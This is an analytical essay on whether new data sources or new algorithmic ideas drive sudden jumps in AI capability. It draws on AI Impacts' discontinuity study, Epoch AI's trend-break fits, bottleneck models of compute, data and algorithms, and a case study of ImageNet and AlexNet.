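# Do New Data or New Ideas Cause Sudden Jumps in AI Capability?

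## The two views and what counts as a sudden jump

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly gradual, with scores on standard tests rising at a rate that researchers can extrapolate. Occasionally there is a capability jump, in which a system or a generation of systems scores well above the earlier trend. People often cite AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012; AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go and chess by playing itself; the chatbots that began to follow instructions well around 2022; and the reasoning models of 2024, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Researchers disagree about what causes these jumps.

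On the data view, a jump happens when developers unlock a data source, making it usable for training at scale for the first time. A data source is anything that supplies training signal: labelled images, web text, games that a system plays against itself, human ratings of answers, or a verifier, which is a program or rule that automatically checks whether an answer is right. The argument for this view is that a network can learn only the regularities in its training signal, however it is designed. Ideas, by contrast, are plentiful, since thousands of researchers produce them and publish many of them. The famous jumps also line up rather well with the unlocking of these sources, in the order listed.

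On the idea view, a jump happens when someone finds a key algorithmic idea about a network's architecture, training objective or training procedure. Defenders of this view can point out that the data usually came first. Web text had accumulated for two decades before anyone trained a large language model on it. The rules of Go, which are enough to generate unlimited games, are ancient, and mathematics problems with known answers are older still. Each time, researchers had the source but lacked a method for training a skilled model with it. If that is right, "unlocking a data source" just means that an algorithm has started to work.

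Which view is right affects how much warning forecasters can expect. Assembling a data source on the scale of web text, or a large stock of checkable problems, takes money and months, and outsiders can often watch it happen. An idea can come from a handful of people and take effect as soon as they run it on chips and data they already have. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a study of sudden advances in past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, argues that advanced AI is more likely to come sooner than predicted, shift power and be dangerous if it arrives through a large jump. It also argues that researchers who expect such a jump should work on how to get warning of it, as well as on when current trends will reach human level.

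### The training stages and the three inputs

Developers build a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model takes in an enormous body of text and at each point predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for poor predictions on unseen text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually occurred, then

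loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and lower is better. A model that always gave the true next token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Anyone who used that model to compress the text would need two bits per token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which here is 4, as if the model were guessing evenly among four tokens each time.

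Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, and often on people's ratings of alternative answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits RL with teaching models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. He also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

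So a jump that begins in RL does not show up in the pretraining loss curve. The 2024 break roughly coincided with heavier use of RL, while the steep fall in loss during 2026 came from pretraining. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and hold at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Under such a policy, a laboratory that tracked only loss could stay under its limit, and its model's capability could still jump during RL.

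Every stage uses three inputs: compute (the arithmetic that a training run performs), algorithms and data. Researchers often measure improvements in both algorithms and data by how much compute they save. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, also describes software progress as a reduction in the training compute that developers need. The compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a change reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. If a change reduces it from 10 units to 2, the gain is 5.

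Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, uses the same accounting in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats capability as "effective compute", the product of training compute and accumulated "compute multipliers". Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add, so if training compute grows at rate c and the multipliers at rate m, effective compute grows at c + m. If that combined rate doubles while c stays the same, the multipliers must grow at 2(c + m) − c, which is 2 + c/m times their old rate. This factor is 3 if c equals m and 2.5 if c is half of m. Cotra estimates it at about 2.5 to 3. A doubling in the speed of overall progress therefore implies a larger change in whatever caused it.

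However, this accounting is not enough to decide between the two views. Cleaner or richer data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance, so a better data set and a better architecture both count as compute multipliers. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

### Two kinds of jump and a way to measure them

Capability can be "well above the earlier trend" after either a one-off rise in level or a lasting change in slope, called a trend break. Suppose measured capability follows a straight line, a + bt, until some date T. After a one-off rise, it follows a + bt + J, so it gains J points once and then improves at the old speed. After a trend break, it follows a + bt + s(t − T), so its lead over the old trend keeps growing.

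AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that arrive at once. Take the previous record and the new one, divide the improvement by the old annual rate, and subtract the time that really passed:

size in years = (new record − old record) / old annual rate − years between them

Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 5 points a year. A year later, a new system scores 120. That 20-point gain would have taken four years at the old rate but took one, so the jump is worth three years of progress. Later systems go back to improving by 5 points a year. This differs from a history in which progress doubles to 10 points a year without a jump.

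| Years after the break | Old trend | One-off rise | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 125 | 120 |
| 3 | 115 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 125 | 140 | 150 |

When the slope doubles, the first new record counts as a jump of only one year, since 10/5 − 1 = 1. By the fifth year, however, that history has risen further than the one with the large one-off jump. The AI Impacts measure suits one-off rises but understates trend breaks, and an observer who sees only one or two points after a break can easily mistake one for the other.

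AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It calls a jump robust if it judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. Across 38 trends, from ship size to chess programs, the group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 distinct events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin.

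These counts are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points in the average trend and 14% of its total progress. AI Impacts judged the arguments for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*.

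Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. The rating of the best chess program showed no such jump between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet did not produce one when measured against the previous two years of results in the same image contest. The AlexNet finding is limited evidence against sudden jumps, because image recognition was improving so fast each year that a system could arrive three years early, surprise everybody and still fall short of the ten-year threshold.

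The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. A hyperbola rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and it fits the naval data better.

Katja Grace, the study's lead author, suggests in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the more basic event in the ten cases was often a change in growth rate, and that the visible jump was its first step. After seven thousand years of building, the tallest structure was 13 metres high. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and four successively taller pyramids followed within about a century. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

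The causes of these jumps were mixed, as they are in the dispute over AI. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors followed discoveries in basic science, which gives some support to the view that ideas cause jumps, although nuclear weapons also took about $23 billion of investment in 2018 dollars. Grace adds that the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances of similar importance, and the study found no jump after most of them. The *Great Eastern* and perhaps the Paris Gun needed no discovery, only someone willing to build something others did not think worthwhile.

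### How pass/fail scoring makes smooth progress look sudden

Some measures of progress jump even though the underlying technology improves gradually. Grace's best example is the Atlantic flight of 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners and counts as 351 years of progress at once. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-holding liner in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But an aircraft has no Atlantic crossing time until it can fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Range and speed both improved gradually, and when range became sufficient, sixteen years of gains in speed appeared in the record at once.

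AI tests often work the same way. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and earns a point only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰. That is about 0.5% at p = 0.90, 8% at 0.95, and 61% at 0.99. A chart of completed tasks can therefore show years of failure and then a leap even though the error rate per step improved steadily.

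Such a jump requires only that existing trends continue, without a new data source or a new idea. Anyone who tracks the right quantity can also see it coming. Grace makes this point about the intercontinental missile, which had to travel very fast to reach its target at all. Somebody who watched rocket speeds gaining on aircraft speeds could have predicted that the record speed for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

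### Testing recent AI progress for a break

Individual tests have floors, ceilings and thresholds, so researchers looking for accelerations prefer to combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places models and tests on a single scale without assuming anything about how capability grows over time or with compute. It finds that the scale can reveal rapid accelerations. Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

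The statistics come from the theory behind school examinations. In the version that Epoch AI uses for mathematics questions, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time. Fitting all the questions and models together gives each model one ability score, which Epoch AI rescales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) gets 150. The spacing between scores depends on the shape of σ, so a claim that progress "doubled" on such an index applies only to that scale, not to intelligence itself.

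Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four metrics: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons grow exponentially, so the researchers took their logarithm. They then fitted eight curves to each metric.

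| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | constant speed |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet | at most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | very mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | acceleration set by p |
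| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | speed grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers scored the curves on prediction. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They mainly compared errors over the following six months. To test how stable the ranking was, they also left out observations in turn and counted how often a different curve would have ranked first. They call this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

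Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics: the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across those three, fitting reasoning models separately gave the best predictions, with a one-off rise followed by a slope two to three times as steep, so both kinds of jump occurred together. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual metrics nearly as well, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including heavier RL, more computation per answer and the written-out reasoning itself.

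WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not concentrated on conditions like those. The three metrics that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a verifier can check the answers. If the data view is right, we would expect this pattern, because progress should speed up where there is a new source of training signal. But WeirdML V2 is only one benchmark, and it has about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few for the test to reliably detect a modest acceleration. Someone who holds the ideas view could also reply that the new training method works best where rewards are clear.

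Elsewhere, Epoch AI dates the breaks to April 2024, when the best score on the Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster, and October 2024, when METR's time horizon began to rise about 40% faster. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A later update from Epoch AI gives a bigger contrast, 14 points a year since those models appeared against 6 for non-reasoning models, but it splits the record by type of model rather than by date. The months of the breaks are also uncertain. When there are few data points, removing one model can greatly shift the point where two fitted lines meet, so a break that seems to come before its supposed cause may only reflect a loose fit.

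In Epoch AI's table of scores, the record rose from 130.0 in June 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 142.7 in December, with the full version of o1. At the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year, that is 2.1 years of progress in half a year, or a jump of about 1.6 years in AI Impacts' units. This is the best-documented break in recent AI, and although it falls far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump, it is important because of the rate of progress that followed.

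Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw a milder change at the time. He put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress was therefore perhaps 50% faster than before, but there were no very large jumps, even though laboratories had greatly scaled up RL.

### When the industry frontier hides a jump

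All these tests follow the frontier, the best score that any laboratory has reached so far, so they can misdate a jump at any one laboratory. For example, if a laboratory trails the leader by 6 points when its own progress doubles from 6 points a year to 12, and the leader continues at 6, the jump will not affect the frontier for a full year.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that something like this had happened. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short comments that began that year, separates the Capabilities Index by company. The 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled. OpenAI overtook the other companies, and for a while its trend nearly matched the industry's. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. Two companies each sped up once, more than a year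 apart, rather than the frontier speeding up twice to four times its original pace.

Epoch AI's table allows a crude check using only the first and last score in each period. Anthropic's best model improved by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by about 13 a year from then to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, the rate was about 22. The dates of these changes match nostalgebraist's. The size of the late break is less certain, because ending at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, lowers the last rate to about 16. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and about 14 between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is much more than double. The first figure is low partly because GPT-4 started so far ahead of other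 models.

The cause of the late break is disputed. METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and, as Cotra reports, concluded that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, and that AI automation of research was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that speedup. The shape of the break is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph of Anthropic's internal index and found that a one-off rise with Mythos, a new and larger family of models, fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. METR had argued against a one-off rise alone.

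nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause, that this is "the large-scale reasoning RL speedup" reaching Anthropic later than it reached OpenAI. The scores raise a difficulty for that reading. Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 7.5 points above its predecessor of four months earlier. The company's progress over the next seven months was slower than its earlier average, at roughly 9 points a year. So reasoning at first brought Anthropic a rise in level and no steeper slope. nostalgebraist's account can survive this if the company adopted the method early and scaled it up late. METR, for its part, had access to evidence from inside Anthropic that could help decide the matter, but its published report leaves out the reasons for blaming automation.

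## What it means for data or an idea to hold up a jump

Someone who says that a data set or an idea caused a jump may mean that it supplied much of the improvement, or that it was the only thing still missing. An input's contribution is its share of the total improvement over some period. The gate is the last missing input, so its arrival determines when the jump happens. An input can make a large contribution without being the gate.

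Suppose better data doubles training efficiency every year for four years, and a new architecture also quadruples it in the third year. Efficiency rises 64-fold, which is six doublings. Four of them came from data, so data contributed two-thirds of the gain. But a chart of progress shows a jump only in the third year, because of the new architecture. A forecaster who knew only the two-thirds figure would have watched data instead of architecture for signs of the jump.

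### When the scarcest input sets the limit

In that example the gains simply multiply, so no input has to wait for another. Often inputs do have to wait. Score each one by the capability it would support if the other two were unlimited, and call the scores C for compute, D for data and A for algorithms. If the inputs cannot replace one another at all, the scarcest one sets the limit:

capability = min(C, D, A)

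If they can partly replace one another, the harmonic mean is a simple alternative. A shortage of one input still hurts badly, but more of the others helps a little:

capability = 3 / (1/C + 1/D + 1/A)

Now let all three scores start at 1 and rise to 10, one after another.

| Event | C | D | A | Scarcest input limits | Inputs partly substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
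| Data arrives | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Compute arrives | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Algorithm arrives | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

Under the scarcest-input rule, capability stays at 1 until the algorithm arrives and then jumps, so the algorithm is the gate. But removing any one of the three inputs would return capability to 1. If we credited each input with the gain that would be lost without it, each would get 100%, for a total of 300%. So showing that the jump could not have happened without the data does not show that data was the gate.

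If the inputs can partly substitute for one another, the jump is smaller but doesn't disappear. The algorithm now adds 7.5 of the 9 points gained, or 83%, and data adds less than half a point. But the formula treats the three inputs identically, so in this model, as in the other, the credit goes to whichever input arrives last. If data had come last, it would have added the 83%.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are. They use the elasticity of output to each input, which is the percentage change in output when that input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. In the table's last column, the elasticity just before the algorithm arrives is 0.83 for algorithms and 0.08 for data. Anyone who could measure these elasticities could identify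 the gate in advance. The elasticities also change as inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues consider two parts of a training process whose compute requirements add together. They show that if only one part keeps improving, the benefit of improving it further falls towards zero, so a spurt of progress stalls.

In practice, inputs can partly replace one another. When fresh text runs out, developers can train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes barely reduce quality, but further passes quickly lose value. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how best to train with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. It matched the baseline recipe with 5.17 times less data by repeating the data, penalising over-complicated fits more heavily, enlarging the models and averaging the predictions of several independently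 trained ones. Developers can also use compute to improve the data. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites efficiency gains of six to nine times from selecting, filtering and synthesising data, and argues that open projects should devote at least 80% of their development compute to this work.

So a developer with spare compute can make up for a fivefold shortage of text, but nothing in these results suggests a way to make up for a thousandfold one. A lack of data could plausibly hold up a jump only where the shortage is large, as it was in the early 2000s, when datasets had a few thousand labelled photographs rather than the millions that came later.

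A jump can also have to wait for an idea whose measured contribution is small. Dwarkesh's *pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes most of the progress it measured to data, but adds that work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. A fix that stops large training runs from failing saves little compute on a small run that would have succeeded anyway.

### Where data ends and algorithms begin

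Applying any of this requires telling data improvements from algorithmic ones, and the usual labels mix the two. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes data quality in the gains that people often call "algorithmic progress". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models algorithmic and data progress with a single coefficient. Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that combining them hides the more important part, data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to larger and better-targeted training sets.

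In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define "algorithm" more narrowly. They count architecture and the training recipe, including how compute is divided between a bigger model and more text. They treat data selection separately and leave it out of their totals because they consider the published estimates, which put the gain at threefold or less, too uncertain.

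To test whether new data or a new algorithm caused a jump, researchers can train one model on the new data with the old training program, and another on the old data with the new program. An improvement in the first model would come from the data, and an improvement in the second from the algorithm. Millidge proposes an experiment of this kind, which would train architectures from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year with equal compute.

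A learned data filter is a classifier trained to predict which web pages will help a model, so that developers can discard the rest. By the swap test, the filter is a data improvement, because the filtered text would help even a team that still used an old training program. But the filter is also a trained program that somebody had to think of, and it gives developers no text they lacked before. So strong evidence that well-chosen data drives progress is not by itself evidence that a lack of new data sources holds up jumps.

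Hazy Research's *What Data‑Centric AI is Not* describes a similar case, a system called Snorkel. Snorkel takes labels from several unreliable sources and estimates how accurate each source is and how much their errors overlap, without needing any examples with known answers. Its output is training data, but the advance was statistical. Hazy Research, some of whose members built Snorkel, says the choice between data and models is not "either-or".

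Distillation is harder to classify as data or an idea. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", or of several teachers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a student one-eighth the size of a group of averaged models kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. The student trains on the teachers' outputs, so if we apply the swap only to the student, we would attribute the gain to data. But the teachers learned from the same 200 million tokens, so their outputs added no new information about the world. Only the recipe and the amount of compute changed.

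Whether a gain counts as new data or a new idea therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. For questions about what holds up a jump, the useful boundary includes the whole process, from raw material to finished model. Distilling a teacher that learned from the same text is then an algorithmic gain achieved with compute, while distilling a competitor's model brings in whatever that competitor's data contained. Games that a system plays against itself are similarly hard to classify, since only the rules come from outside.

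### Wissner-Gross's lag argument

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross, tries to identify the gate from dates alone. The argument has four premises:

1. Each major advance in AI rests on a key algorithm and a key data set, and both have a date.
2. The algorithm had usually existed for many years before the advance, and the data set for only a few.
3. If an input was available for years and the advance still did not come, something else was missing, most likely the input that appeared shortly before it did.
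4. The research literature holds many "latent" algorithms of this kind, which large, high-quality data sets can bring out once engineers have tuned them to current hardware.

Wissner-Gross concludes that data sets may have been the limiting factor and that prioritizing them might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude. Six cases support the second premise.

| Advance | Key algorithm | Lag in years | Key data set | Lag in years |
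|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
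| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |

The algorithm lags total 109 years and average 18.2, while the data lags total 16 years and average 2.7. The medians are close to these averages, at 18.5 and 2.5 years, so no single case produces the gap. But the promised speedup does not follow from the gap, because a data lag measures the time between a data set's completion and the breakthrough, not how much sooner anyone could have built the data set.

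Wissner-Gross's dating method also favours the essay's conclusion. For five of the six algorithms, he gives the age of an ancestor and says that the winning system used a "variant". He also makes Watson's data look newer than it was by dating the documents from their last update, a year earlier, although Wikipedia itself was ten years old. If GoogLeNet's algorithm is dated from GoogLeNet's own design, its lag is zero, and the data set was available before the algorithm. A defender can reply that the ancestor contained the hard idea and that any competent group would have found the variant once the data existed. This is plausible for some of the cases but weak for GoogLeNet. On the same contest data, the winning error rate fell from 16.4% to 6.7% in the two years up to GoogLeNet's win, so later variants and the hardware they ran on removed more than half of the remaining errors.

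Wissner-Gross also started with successes and looked backwards. A count that started with data sets would look very different. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* describes an analysis by Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues of five years of machine-learning papers, in which eight data sets each appeared more than 500 times and most appeared in fewer than ten papers. A new data set is therefore a poor predictor of a breakthrough. Breakthroughs could still depend on new data, though, even if most new data sets are ignored. Stronger evidence against that idea would be breakthroughs whose data had been available for decades, which a list of six can easily miss. For example, the Go programs that later learned from self-play needed little data beyond the game's ancient rules.

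Cause and effect may also run the other way. If researchers assemble a data set when they sense that methods are nearly good enough to use it, the data will appear shortly before the advance even if algorithms were the limiting factor. ImageNet is the best counterexample. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, ignored a mentor's advice to "grow with your field" and not leap so far ahead of it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, recalls in Schwarz (2025), *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, that most people wondered why collecting a data set would be intellectually interesting. The readiness of neural networks was not why ImageNet was built, which rules out reverse causation in one of the six cases. Wissner-Gross gives no such history for the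 other five.

The essay has no column for compute. Record-setting systems nearly always run on recent machines, so a hardware column would also show short lags, and by the reasoning of the third premise, hardware would be just as good a candidate for the gate. Tasks need very different amounts of computation, so steady growth in compute would reach their thresholds in different years. Hardware could therefore explain why speech recognition came in 1994 and translation in 2005, even if Wissner-Gross replied that faster chips became available to every field at about the same time.

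The Atari case looks odd because the Arcade Learning Environment contains no recorded examples. It is an emulator, software that runs old video games and lets a program play them. It does supply training signal, so it counts as a data source in the broad sense, and leaving it out changes the averages only slightly, to 17.2 and 2.8 years. Its date is a problem, though, because the games were decades old by 2015 and only the software that connected them to a learning program was new. If such an interface sets the date of a data source, some of the "data" in the argument is engineering.

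The essay ends with a forecast that makes part of its argument testable. Wissner-Gross suggests that we might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines that within a few years would write long creative works, pass standardised exams or even pass the Turing test, if someone trained them on the right data. Machines did learn to write at length and pass exams, but with the transformer, an architecture that Google published in 2017, after the essay, and with far more computing power than anyone used in 2015. Wissner-Gross was right to expect these abilities from text, but his suggestion that only the right data was missing looks wrong.

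### Morris's four breakthroughs

Jack Morris updated the data view for language models in a 2025 essay, which Freethink republished as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Morris names four breakthroughs and pairs each with a source of data that developers were using at scale for the first time. Deep neural networks, beginning with AlexNet in 2012, learned from ImageNet. Transformers learned from the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Morris dates to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, used people's ratings. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learned from verifiers.

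The methods, by contrast, were old. Morris traces the training objective of language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use after pretraining to 1992. The specific inventions were also replaceable. Without AlexNet, another architecture might have handled ImageNet, and without transformers, developers might have settled for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. As evidence, Morris cites a project whose researchers spent about a year adjusting a different architecture, a state-space model, in hundreds of ways. It eventually performed about as well as the transformer-based BERT when trained on the same data. Morris infers that each data set limits how much any model can learn from it, and that the next leap will come from a new source of data, perhaps video or robots.

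Face recognition is an older example of the same pattern. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros's account, in which three different algorithms achieved the breakthrough at about the same time and performed about equally well. Efros credits the breakthrough to the realisation that the programs needed to see images without faces as well as images with them. This supports Morris's view that methods are interchangeable. It also shows that a realisation about what to train on is an idea, even if its effect comes through the data.

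Morris's own wording suggests an objection. He writes that AlexNet and its successors "unlocked ImageNet", that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet, and that human-feedback training "allowed us to learn from" human labels. In each case, the method makes the data usable. ImageNet had been public since 2009 and the web since the 1990s, so the method arrived last, and the input that arrives last is the one that holds up the jump. His forecast about video follows the same pattern. Google already has the data, since it owns YouTube, and Morris expects it to train on the videos once models become efficient enough or computers powerful enough.

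The best defence of the view that data held up the jump is that almost anyone could have supplied the method. If several architectures would have worked, no particular idea mattered much, and someone was bound to find one of them soon after the data became available. For transformers, Gundlach and colleagues estimate an advantage over LSTMs of about 77 times in compute at 2017 scales, and they cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute budgets of notable models. At that rate, developers with only LSTMs would have needed about three more years to reach the same result by using more compute, and longer if the advantage grows with scale, as the experiments suggest. The state-space model does not shorten this estimate much, because its designers needed a year to match a level of performance they already knew was possible.

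The inferred ceiling is also less constraining than it sounds. Two models can reach the same score because they have extracted everything from the data, or because they share a limit on size or compute. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records that the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017 on a shared training set. Better methods and hardware removed 92% of the errors without a new data source, so for years even the winning models were far from the ceiling set by the data.

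Morris dates a source by its first use at scale, whereas Wissner-Gross usually dates it by its creation. First use and breakthrough coincide almost by definition, since nobody records a breakthrough from a source until a system has learned from it. The pairing of four breakthroughs with four sources describes well what changed in training, but we also need cases in which the inputs arrived at different times to show what had been holding up progress.

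### ImageNet and AlexNet, one input at a time

ImageNet is the best such case, because the inputs arrived years apart and results from an annual contest show what each combination could do. Li began the project at Princeton in 2007. Her earlier data set, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images. For ImageNet, she wanted examples of every kind of object people commonly meet, with categories taken from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired undergraduates would take more than 18 years to label the millions of images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can hire casual workers online, cut that to two years, so ImageNet itself depended on a new way of hiring people.

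ImageNet appeared in 2009 and drew little notice at first, but it grew to more than 14 million images. From 2010 its creators ran a contest on a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each program could name five objects per picture, and its answer counted as an error if none of the five matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives the results.

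| Year | Best entry without a deep network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | no entry |
| 2011 | 25.8% | no entry |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% |

The ImageNet contest comes close to testing what the data would have achieved without the network. No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011 (*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, 2019), and in those two years the error fell by 2.4 points. In 2012 the best conventional system did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, while AlexNet, trained on the same images, did almost ten points better. Running older methods on graphics processors (GPUs) did not close the gap either. The team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects trained a conventional classifier on a GPU and had a localisation error of 42.5%, against AlexNet's 34.2% a year later. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*,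 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) also trained their network on the 2010 contest's data and did considerably better than the earlier record, so the same data could have produced a much better result in 2010.

**Without the data set.** The evidence that AlexNet needed a large data set is less direct, because nobody entered it in a contest with only 9,000 images. Russakovsky does say, "Without the data, you can't get the results." AlexNet's design differed little from the networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwritten digits, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with 60,000 in a LeCun network of 1998. Understanding AI concludes that LeCun could not have trained a network that large because he lacked both the images and the chips. A network with so many parameters can memorise a small collection of pictures and learn little that applies to new ones.

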